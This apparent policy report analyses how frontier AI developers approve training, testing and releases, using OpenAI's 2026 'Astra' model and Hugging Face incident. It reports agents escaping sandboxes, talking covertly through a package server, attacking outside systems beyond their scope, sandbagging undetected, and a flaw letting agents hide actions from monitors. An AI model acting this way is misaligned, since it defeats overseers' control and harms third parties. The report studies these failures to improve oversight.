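OpenAI read its loose wording cautiously in this case. It could have cited Irregular's finding as a reason to keep Astra at the High level, but it chose the stricter label. With a rival about to launch, other executives could use the same wording to justify the less strict label without breaking any rule.

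The phrase "cannot rule out", which OpenAI used about Astra in August, raises a related problem. Under the framework, the advisory group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research, but the framework does not state whether work may continue at full speed during that research. OpenAI chose to pause some work, but another company could say "we cannot rule it out" and carry on. The phrase describes the evidence as much as the model, since a developer that tests badly can't rule out anything. Developers therefore have a reason to test well if doubt leads to a hold, and a reason to avoid finding out if doubt leads to a release.

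### Tests that stop working

AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cybersecurity test and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all twelve attempts. Researchers call such a test saturated. It can still show that a weaker model has caught up, but it can't measure how far ahead a stronger one is, except in speed and cost.

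Tests of safeguards saturate too. OpenAI dropped two of its tests of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to take over a model, because recent models had saturated them. Astra scored 99.99% on another safeguard test, which checks whether users can override higher-priority instructions. A developer could cite scores like these indefinitely as evidence of safety. To prevent this, the criterion could require that a test be retired once any model scores above, say, 95%, and replaced with a harder one before the next release.

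A harder problem arises when the model can detect that it is being tested. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, but OpenAI's measurements catch only the cases in which the model writes this reasoning down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when testers told Astra to do badly on evaluations on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, it could do so without detection. OpenAI's framework requires testers to overcome sandbagging or to use a cautious estimate of what the model could do without it, but they have to notice the sandbagging first. OpenAI has not reported that Astra sandbags without being told to, so for now the result is mainly a reason to distrust low capability scores that no other evidence supports.

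AISI ran into the same difficulty when it tested Astra before its release. The institute placed the model in a simulation, with the filters against cyberattacks off, and looked for attacks on software outside the scope of the assigned security test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks after AISI made the limits explicit in the instructions. It often asked for permission first, received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

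OpenAI's own simulation had ranked the two models in the opposite order, with many attacks by Sol and none by Astra, and the company described Astra as its most aligned model to date. The two tests measured different kinds of misconduct, so their results don't contradict each other. But if a criterion had required a new model to stay within its scope at least as well as the old one, Astra would have passed on OpenAI's test and failed on AISI's. Anyone who chose the test after seeing the results could therefore have decided whether Astra passed.

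According to AISI, the main limitation of its result is that Astra was aware of the simulation and might behave differently with real targets. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the behaviour concerning. Jackson quotes him as saying that the model's reasoning was uncertain and that it attacked even targets it had stated were real. A criterion can partly address this by treating a clean run as inconclusive if the model identified it as a test. A failed run should probably still count as a failure in that case, because a model that attacks whenever it believes its targets aren't real could be mistaken about them.

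AISI published the test results on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's rollout began. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, because the tests took place before release, but no threshold in its framework depended on them.

### A threshold without its safeguards

OpenAI's Critical level had a more basic gap. For a High model, the framework points to a standard for safeguards and gives examples of how to test them. For a Critical model in any of its three areas of risk, its only instruction is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This was defensible in April 2025, because OpenAI wrote that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one.

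In the same announcement, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It had not changed its framework since April 2025. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised Astra's protections rather than following an existing standard.

OpenAI has a partial answer, which is that it may have satisfied the rule on a literal reading. The halt applies until the company has "specified" safeguards, and the framework does not require it to specify them there. By 18 August, OpenAI had published requirements for isolating risky workloads, cutting them off from the internet and monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Many workloads stayed paused until they complied.

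But it satisfies the rule only because almost any list would. OpenAI wrote these requirements when it already had a particular model that needed to meet them, and it published no minimum score for the safeguards as a whole. The safeguards may well have been good, but nobody outside the company could check them against a standard that predated the model.

As of the start of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the framework rewrite that Axios reported in August. In its November post on staged safety reviews, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for assessing safeguards. The difference could be loose drafting. Unless OpenAI has published a revision, its framework still specifies no safeguards for the Critical levels for biological weapons and AI self-improvement.

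## Choosing which decisions need approval

Most release criteria apply when a company is about to deploy a model. But the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a body that ruled only on public launches would not have had to consider it, however clear its criteria were.

### The human decisions before the Hugging Face attack

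OpenAI has published two accounts of the incident, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many were not allowed to use the internet or contact each other. But they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. Starting in May, agents in training runs used that server to leave each other messages, and some got onto the internet through it.

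| Date in 2026 | What staff had noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
| 5–6 July | The server had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known routes |
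| 7 July | The rebuilt server was running | Staff resumed the cybersecurity evaluations |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the attack on Hugging Face | Staff stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

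The restart on 7 July was probably the best opportunity for a hold. A body with an approval right could have kept the evaluations stopped by withholding approval, which would have lost a few days' testing of a model with no launch date. But the body would have needed to hear about the earlier warnings. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although on-call staff had identified it on 27 June. A body that heard only about a compromised server and its repair might well have approved the restart.

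OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident. Not For Private Gain point out that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee took part in the earlier decisions or had even heard of the earlier escapes. The agreements that let OpenAI restructure in 2025 reportedly gave the committee a right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, but OpenAI has not published how it defines those, so it is unclear whether resuming a risky evaluation counts. Kolter, the committee's chair, has testified to two formal requests for delay, which Not For Private Gain describe as delays to releases.

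The independent investigation doesn't settle this either, because it excludes the warnings of May and June. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff responded to the earlier warnings.

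### Seven decisions a body could cover

A developer makes at least seven kinds of decision at which a body could require approval:

| Decision | What can go wrong before the next decision | What approval costs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or resuming a training run | The model learns to cheat, or acts on systems it can reach from the training environment | Idle computers, and delay to every later step |
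| Running a risky evaluation | A model without its filters attacks real systems | Late evidence about what the model can do |
| Internal deployment | The model damages company systems or speeds up work on a successor that nobody is ready to control | Slower work, and fewer chances to see failures in ordinary use |
| Access for partners | A partner puts the model into its own product | Slower joint products and outside testing |
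| Limited release | Customers misuse the model, or share or lose their accounts | Less feedback from users |
| General release | Misuse spreads widely, and the developer can't recall published weights | Lost revenue, and customers who leave for rivals |
| Upgrades and new tools | An approved model gains abilities that nobody tested | Slower improvements, including safety fixes |

The evidence for covering training is fairly good. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs that had contributed to the research model and found that the agents probed systems outside their task more as training went on. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A check partway through might have caught it before anyone tested the model on cybersecurity. Training can also cause harm directly. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a model that uploaded a file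 of research data to the internet without permission, during either training or evaluation.

But requiring approval at this point slows research. After the July incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and assessed research workloads individually before letting them resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many workloads were still waiting in mid-August for staff to move them to more secure systems.

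Requiring approval for evaluations is more awkward, because a release body depends on their results. Turning off a model's filters reveals its full abilities but also makes the test dangerous. Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it can run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). A short stop seems reasonable, but a long one would leave the company deciding on releases with little idea of what its models could do.

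A body could instead approve a test with conditions. The evaluation behind the July attack had 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One condition could have been a limit on the time agents spent on those 198 tasks. This would have lost some information, since a first solution would be worth knowing about, but it might have removed much of the motive to cheat.

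Internal deployment has a similar problem. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI says it gave some employees a model built for long tasks and then saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests, improved monitoring and restored limited access. Refusing all internal use would have prevented those failures, but OpenAI might then have discovered them among its customers. Approval for a small group of employees, with a second decision before wider use, would keep most of the benefit of internal use. The second decision matters because OpenAI's staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and company infrastructure (IT Home, 2026).

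Once a company shares a model with other firms, the body may also need power over those firms. When the body approves a partner's access, it should specify which products the partner may put the model into. Otherwise the partner in effect makes the next release decision, as the reported test of GPT-4 in India shows.

Upgrades are easy to overlook because the model itself may not change. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, it found that adding its production software and standing instructions could cut that rate more than a hundredfold. If the surrounding software matters that much, approval of a model should cover the software too. A developer that later gives the model new tools or removes a confirmation step is deploying a different system, even if the weights are identical.

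### How far the frameworks reach inside the company

OpenAI has two frameworks with different coverage. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, including internal deployment, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The requirement would not have applied to the research model during training or testing unless OpenAI had rated it Critical.

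OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is narrower. It covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight. The July incident fits that description quite well, but "in some cases" lets OpenAI decide when the framework applies to internal models. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still its foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The broader commitment is therefore voluntary, while the one California can enforce with fines has weaker coverage of internal use.

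Other developers' plans also provide for review before release. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic's plan escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. Under Google DeepMind's plan, the company's response went to internal councils once a model reached an alert threshold. A model can reach a threshold during training, so either arrangement could involve senior people early. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the paper's description of it may be out of date.

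METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that developers' policies schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Testing during training gives an approval body earlier information. But these schedules treat testing as a way to discover danger, and in July the test itself was dangerous. OpenAI's November scheme of staged reviews has the same weakness on its own, because the first review comes when a model leaves the research stage, and the whole Hugging Face incident happened before that point.

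### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's main answer to that gap is to extend safety cases to training. In September 2026 it published guidelines for documenting why a frontier training run would be safe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as calling full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and saying it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. In November OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases, which suggests some progress but doesn't show how demanding they are.

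Safety cases need some adapting to cover decisions about training. They come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and concern whether to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development decisions, including training and fine-tuning. A developer can test a finished model before deploying it, but the model doesn't exist before the training run, so the argument has to rest on other things, such as how earlier models behaved, whether the sandbox holds and how quickly staff can stop the run. The case can also go out of date during the run, so reviewers would need to review it again as checkpoints appear.

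OpenAI's guidelines cover much of this, including analysis of previous runs, containment, monitoring, the ability to pause or roll back, and written dissents in which staff describe how the run might fail. If a requirement like this had applied to the restart on 7 July, someone would have had to explain why agents that had already escaped through the package server could not do it again. A reviewer could have refused approval for lack of that explanation, without having to prove that an attack was coming.

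The guidelines list the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist as approvers. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, because he wants many people to be able to veto a run and doesn't want them all at one level of management. More vetoes make a careless approval less likely only if the approvers are somewhat independent of each other and look at the evidence themselves. Three executives who rely on the same summary could all miss the same warning. thezvi also doubts that meeting every item on the list would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

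### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has chosen a simpler measure for one kind of internal deployment: an experimental waiting period, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human understanding.

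As worded, the wait does not apply to a model that only matches earlier ones, and it does not stop staff from using a new model for safety testing, security or ordinary office work. Allowing safety work makes sense, since two weeks of safety research with the best available model could be useful. But someone has to decide what counts as capability research, and a tool that makes training code more reliable, for example, helps with both safety and capability. The wording also leaves unclear whether staff may use a checkpoint for capability research before training has finished.

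The wait would slow progress only a little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the company went without any AI help for 14 days, it would lose about a week of progress at its current pace. It would lose less in practice, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Amodei, who also wants a speed limit in law, recommends 60 to 90 days, which on the same assumption would delay progress by at most 30 to 45 days per frontier model.

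Unlike an approval right, a two-week waiting period lets research with the new model begin on day 15 even if the tests are incomplete, unless someone intervenes. It gives a release body time to look for problems but doesn't require it to reach a conclusion. A stronger rule would combine a minimum wait with an approval right, so that capability research couldn't begin until the wait had ended and the body had agreed.

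### Reviewing changes instead of every run

Requiring approval at every step could overwhelm the body. Suppose it can properly examine ten proposals a month, and researchers want to start 300 runs a month in which models use tools. The body would have to either let the backlog grow by 290 proposals a month or give each one a thirtieth of the attention it needs. Researchers would soon treat approval as a formality. According to press reports cited in the attorneys general's letter, OpenAI's staff already have trouble keeping up with evaluations because the company often runs several at once and they produce so much data.

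The usual remedy is to approve a type of work once and review it again when something important changes. OpenAI's first framework tied testing to such a change. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company was to run dangerous-capability evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so it would trigger six rounds of tests, however many training runs it involved.

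An approval rule could use three triggers:

- **Capability:** the model scores higher, by a set margin, on a dangerous-capability test than the last model the body approved.
- **Access:** the model can reach something new, such as the internet, company code, stored passwords or outside users.
- **Autonomy:** agents may work for longer, in larger groups or with fewer human confirmations.

OpenAI's monitoring rule already combines the first two. It covers all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. There is some evidence for the third, since OpenAI found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board.

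However, triggers based on planned changes would have missed the restart on 7 July, because nobody had decided to give the agents more access, and the repairs were supposed to reduce it. An access trigger therefore has to include access that agents obtain for themselves. thezvi would also count failed breach attempts as incidents. On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed, 18 days before others succeeded. Counting every failed attempt could lead to a lot of reviews, but the first attempt by a new route seems worth reviewing.

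An actual escape should cancel any existing approval, so that a restart needs a new one. OpenAI came closer to this after a smaller escape in September than it had in July, when staff resumed the evaluations two days after discovering the compromised server. After an agent in training got limited internet access on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of the restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI is also revising its incident plan to specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

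Stopping a run should not need the body's approval. An on-call engineer who sees a possible escape needs to act in minutes, and a mistaken stop does far less harm than a missed one. OpenAI has built a control system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT Home. If the engineer can stop a run but only the body can restart it, the body has time to consider the evidence while the agents are stopped.

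This arrangement leaves routine work to automated monitors, so it works only as well as they do. In October, METR and Redwood reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A body that approves a category of runs because monitors will watch them should make the approval lapse if the monitoring fails.

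## Setting up a body that can refuse

If only the release body can approve a launch or restart a stopped run, it matters a lot who its members are and what they know. Its designers have to decide who appoints and removes members, what members may consider, whether a launch must wait for their decision, what information they can see, who works for them, who can overrule them and what they publish. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the best-documented example, because two states negotiated its powers and outside critics have since checked whether the company is following the terms.

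### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI created its safety committee in May 2024, with Altman, the chief executive, as a member. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and it began with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Including a chief executive has a benefit, because he knows things that outside directors don't. But Altman was also responsible for the launches the committee would examine. He left the committee later that year, and *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that observers saw his departure as giving it more independence.

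In September 2024, OpenAI turned the panel into an independent committee of the board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns. OpenAI did not say that a release needed the committee's approval.

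In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business, which a nonprofit controlled, into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have objected. They agreed not to in return for about 20 commitments. Five paragraphs of the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI bear directly on the committee:

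| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest" |
| 9 | The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions |
| 10 | The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and may attend all the company's board and committee meetings |
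| 11 | The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the risk thresholds would permit it |
| 14 | Within a year, at least one more director serves only on the nonprofit's board |

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity. Delaware secured parallel commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out that under state law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

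Paragraph 11 covers dangers outside the thresholds. Under it, the committee could have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authorisation, which no published threshold covered. However, the agreement doesn't oblige the committee to refuse a model that fails a criterion, so the committee could also approve such a model.

### Who appoints and removes the members

Executives can appoint people who know the technology well, but those people will probably find it hard to refuse the executives who appointed them. A board can appoint some of its own directors, who have authority over management but limited time. Members appointed by an outside party are more independent but may understand the models less well. The rules for removing members matter at least as much as the rules for appointing them, because a member whom management can replace a week before a launch isn't very independent. Fixed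 terms, with removal only for misconduct or incapacity, would protect members, but the company would have to keep a poorly chosen member for years.

OpenAI draws the committee from the nonprofit's directors, nearly all of whom also sit on the company's board. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026, Kolter was the only one who did not. OpenAI had not yet named the second director that paragraph 14 required by late October. In July it had instead added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks buy OpenAI's services.

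OpenAI filled the gap on 9 September with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Choosing someone with these views suggests that OpenAI did not want a docile committee. It went slightly further than paragraph 14 required by putting him on the committee as well as the nonprofit's board.

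The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' review of the agreement's first year, accepts that his appointment meets the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors now serve solely on the nonprofit's board. If the committee's other members have not changed since 2024, three of its five members are also directors of the company they oversee.

The overlap can help because directors who sit on both boards know the company's plans and can make sure that management carries out the committee's decisions. But they may have backed a launch for months as company directors before they judge it as committee members. Investors can also remove them from the company board. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), shareholders can do this by a two-thirds vote, for up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Kolter and Christiano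 do not sit on the company board, so this does not apply to them.

The agreement with California sets no terms of office for committee members and no grounds for removing them. Presumably the nonprofit's board decides, so nine directors who sit on both boards could replace the other two on the committee. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its membership. A designer could close this gap by requiring notice and written reasons for any removal.

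### What the members may weigh

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance competing interests. At Anthropic, for example, these are the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to balance interests this way on safety and security. Under the charter, a director can't justify a release by arguing that a delay would upset investors. The rule also protects a director who votes to refuse a release, since an investor can't easily complain that the director neglected profits.

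The case for balancing is that delay can hurt people too, such as patients who would have benefited from a model's medical research. A body that counted only dangers might never approve anything. But OpenAI's rule avoids this problem because benefits to humanity count towards the mission.

The rule is weak because directors can restate a commercial argument as one about the mission. A director could sincerely believe that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of a less careful rival, and that humanity would be worse off if the rival won. To exclude such arguments, the rule could limit the committee to evidence about the model's risks, benefits and safeguards. If competition then seemed important enough to justify a release, whoever had the power to override the committee would have to give that reason openly. It's also unclear whether paragraph 8 covers the first decision, because it addresses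 directors and committee members, while OpenAI's published framework gives that decision to the chief executive or a delegate.

The nonprofit also has money at stake. Its holding in the company was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend on its charitable programmes over a year. It also holds a warrant for more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this warrant could bias the committee towards speed. Committee members are not allowed to consider stockholders' financial interests, but they could reasonably think that money for curing diseases serves the mission.

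Some members may have conflicts of interest. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which relies on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, D'Angelo held equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. More use of OpenAI's models means more demand for chips, though this is not the same as a stake in a particular launch. A release body should probably require members to declare such interests and stand aside where they matter. OpenAI promised to have a conflict-of-interest policy but has not disclosed the details.

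### Whether a launch waits for an answer

If the body holds an approval right, no release can go ahead until the body approves it. This is the safer default, but it lets members block a launch by doing nothing, without explaining why. A deadline solves this only if missing it sends the decision to a higher body. If missing it counted as consent, management could submit a report with little detail and wait for the deadline to pass.

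The California agreement promises "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". The scope of this right is unclear because accounts of the earlier practice differ. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement describes a power to delay, while its April 2025 framework lets leadership decide and the board reverse the decision. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, such as the ability to "request delays". On this evidence, "effective" might mean only that the committee can stop a launch if it acts in time.

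But Kolter also testified in May 2026 that the committee had delayed models by asking for more data before its "final review", which suggests that launches wait for that review. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (InternetUA, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that also describes the committee as having the final say on releases. The contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI has published neither. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised its framework to include the powers the states negotiated.

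The voting rule can matter as much as the default. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of five members has a 50% chance of objecting to an unsafe model and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one, and that they judge independently:

| Objections needed for a hold | Unsafe models held | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 50% | 1% |
| Two of five | 81% | 8% |
| One of five | 97% | 41% |

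Letting any two members hold a launch catches many more unsafe models than majority voting does, with a moderate increase in wrongful holds. At OpenAI, it would also let Kolter and Christiano refuse a launch together without persuading anyone from the company's board. The benefit depends on the members judging independently. If all five read the same briefing and reached the same view, each rule would hold half of the unsafe models and a tenth of the safe ones.

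### What the members see, and who helps them

Under paragraph 10, Kolter receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other information they get about safety and security, so management can't brief its own board on a danger and leave him out. This right doesn't help if the board is also unaware of the danger. For example, before the Hugging Face attack, the early warnings had not reached even the leaders who handled the July incident.

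Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the committee hears about incidents of this kind. In November 2026, California sued both the nonprofit and the company. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

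Five part-time directors can't read the logs of thousands of agents, so they have to rely on summaries. But the people who write the summaries may work for those who want the release. One option is to decide in advance what members must receive at the same time as management does, such as every failed criterion, every escape from a test environment and every written dissent by safety staff. Members should also be able to question any employee without a manager present. A committee would still need people to follow up on what it learned.

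*Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give away money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This suggests he expected the company's own staff to do most of the checking. OpenAI has dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

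Company staff know the systems, but their pay and promotion depend on the organisation they are checking. A committee's own staff would be freer to disagree with management, but they would lose touch with the technology unless they worked alongside the researchers who develop it. A mix seems sensible, perhaps a small permanent staff that can borrow company specialists for particular reviews.

Under paragraph 13 of the California agreement, the company must give OpenAI's nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides. But most of the directors who would have to demand the staff also run the company's board.

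OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to the September criticism. It has since appointed Christiano, which resolves the complaint about the missing director and reduces the overlap a little. In early December 2026 there was still no public sign of dedicated staff for the committee.

### Overrides and records

A body that nobody can overrule might block a useful model by mistake, with no remedy. But if the chief executive can overrule it, the body is only an adviser. Giving the override to a board partly avoids both problems, provided that the directors see the same evidence as the body and have to justify their decision. The rules could require more than a simple majority, written reasons, and a few days' wait between the override and the release.

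The agreement with California names nobody who may overrule OpenAI's committee. If the agreement gives the committee a true approval right, Altman would breach it by launching a model that the committee had refused. The nonprofit's board may still be able to overrule its own committee. OpenAI might not have to tell the attorney general beforehand, since a single override would arguably leave the committee's authority unchanged.

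The committee's proceedings are confidential, so the public learned of its formal requests for delay only from Kolter's testimony in the Musk case. Confidentiality lets members speak more freely and protects detailed reasons for a hold, which might describe a weakness that attackers could use. But it also means that outsiders cannot distinguish a committee that examines every model and finds nothing wrong from one that never examines any.

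A short public entry for each decision could give the model, the date, the result, the number of dissenting votes and whether anyone overrode it, without revealing much that is dangerous. The attorneys general could receive the full reasons, since senior company staff have already agreed to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter. The California agreement also requires OpenAI to report annually on its mission, and Not For Private Gain calls for the first report to disclose when and how the committee has used its authority.

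### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for deployment. Before deploying the model, they had to share their decision and the supporting reports with the company's board and its trust, but did not need their consent. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy may have changed this procedure.

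An officer can work on safety full time and act within hours, which a committee of outside directors can't. But the officer is also an insider. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Financial Express lists his holding in September 2026 at about 242 million shares, including some options. That holding was worth roughly $21.5 billion at the closing price on 20 November. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the remaining fifth of that sum would still be over $4 billion.

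The trust avoids this conflict. Its five trustees are supposed to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and they hold a single special share that has no economic value but lets them elect and remove directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that this will let them choose a majority of the board. But Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of seven directors directly, and that other shareholders, among whom the founders hold a majority of votes, elect three more. On this account, the trust can count on only three seats, because although it nominates the seventh director, the company can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

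In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks more like a good general governance body than an AI safety body.

Even a trust with a secure majority would be slow to stop a launch. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. They would have to find out about the danger, replace directors, and rely on the new board to order management to stop. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. The committee is better placed to act quickly, but it is unclear whether it can refuse a release on its own authority.

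Since Anthropic's listing in November, the founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, so they can resist pressure from outside investors to launch early. Other shareholders also cannot force them to wait. The share price gives everyone in the company a daily measure of what a delay might cost. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, against an offer price of $83.

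The people who make appointments at Anthropic have less to gain from a launch than those at OpenAI, but their power over release decisions is less direct. A new arrangement could combine the strengths of both by having financially disinterested trustees appoint a committee whose approval is required for releases.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. A model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels can be generally released only after the appropriate governance body has found its safety case adequate.

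That is formally an approval right, and its wording is clearer than OpenAI's. It is also practical, since councils of senior employees can draw on people who know the model and can meet at short notice. But the framework does not specify which council decides in a given case, protect council members from removal, or rule out an override by Google's executives. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a council could maintain a refusal that the executives opposed.

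### What outside evaluators add

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company for a period with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised to match it. By the end of November, METR, SecureBio and Accenture had "employee-like access" at Anthropic, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks:

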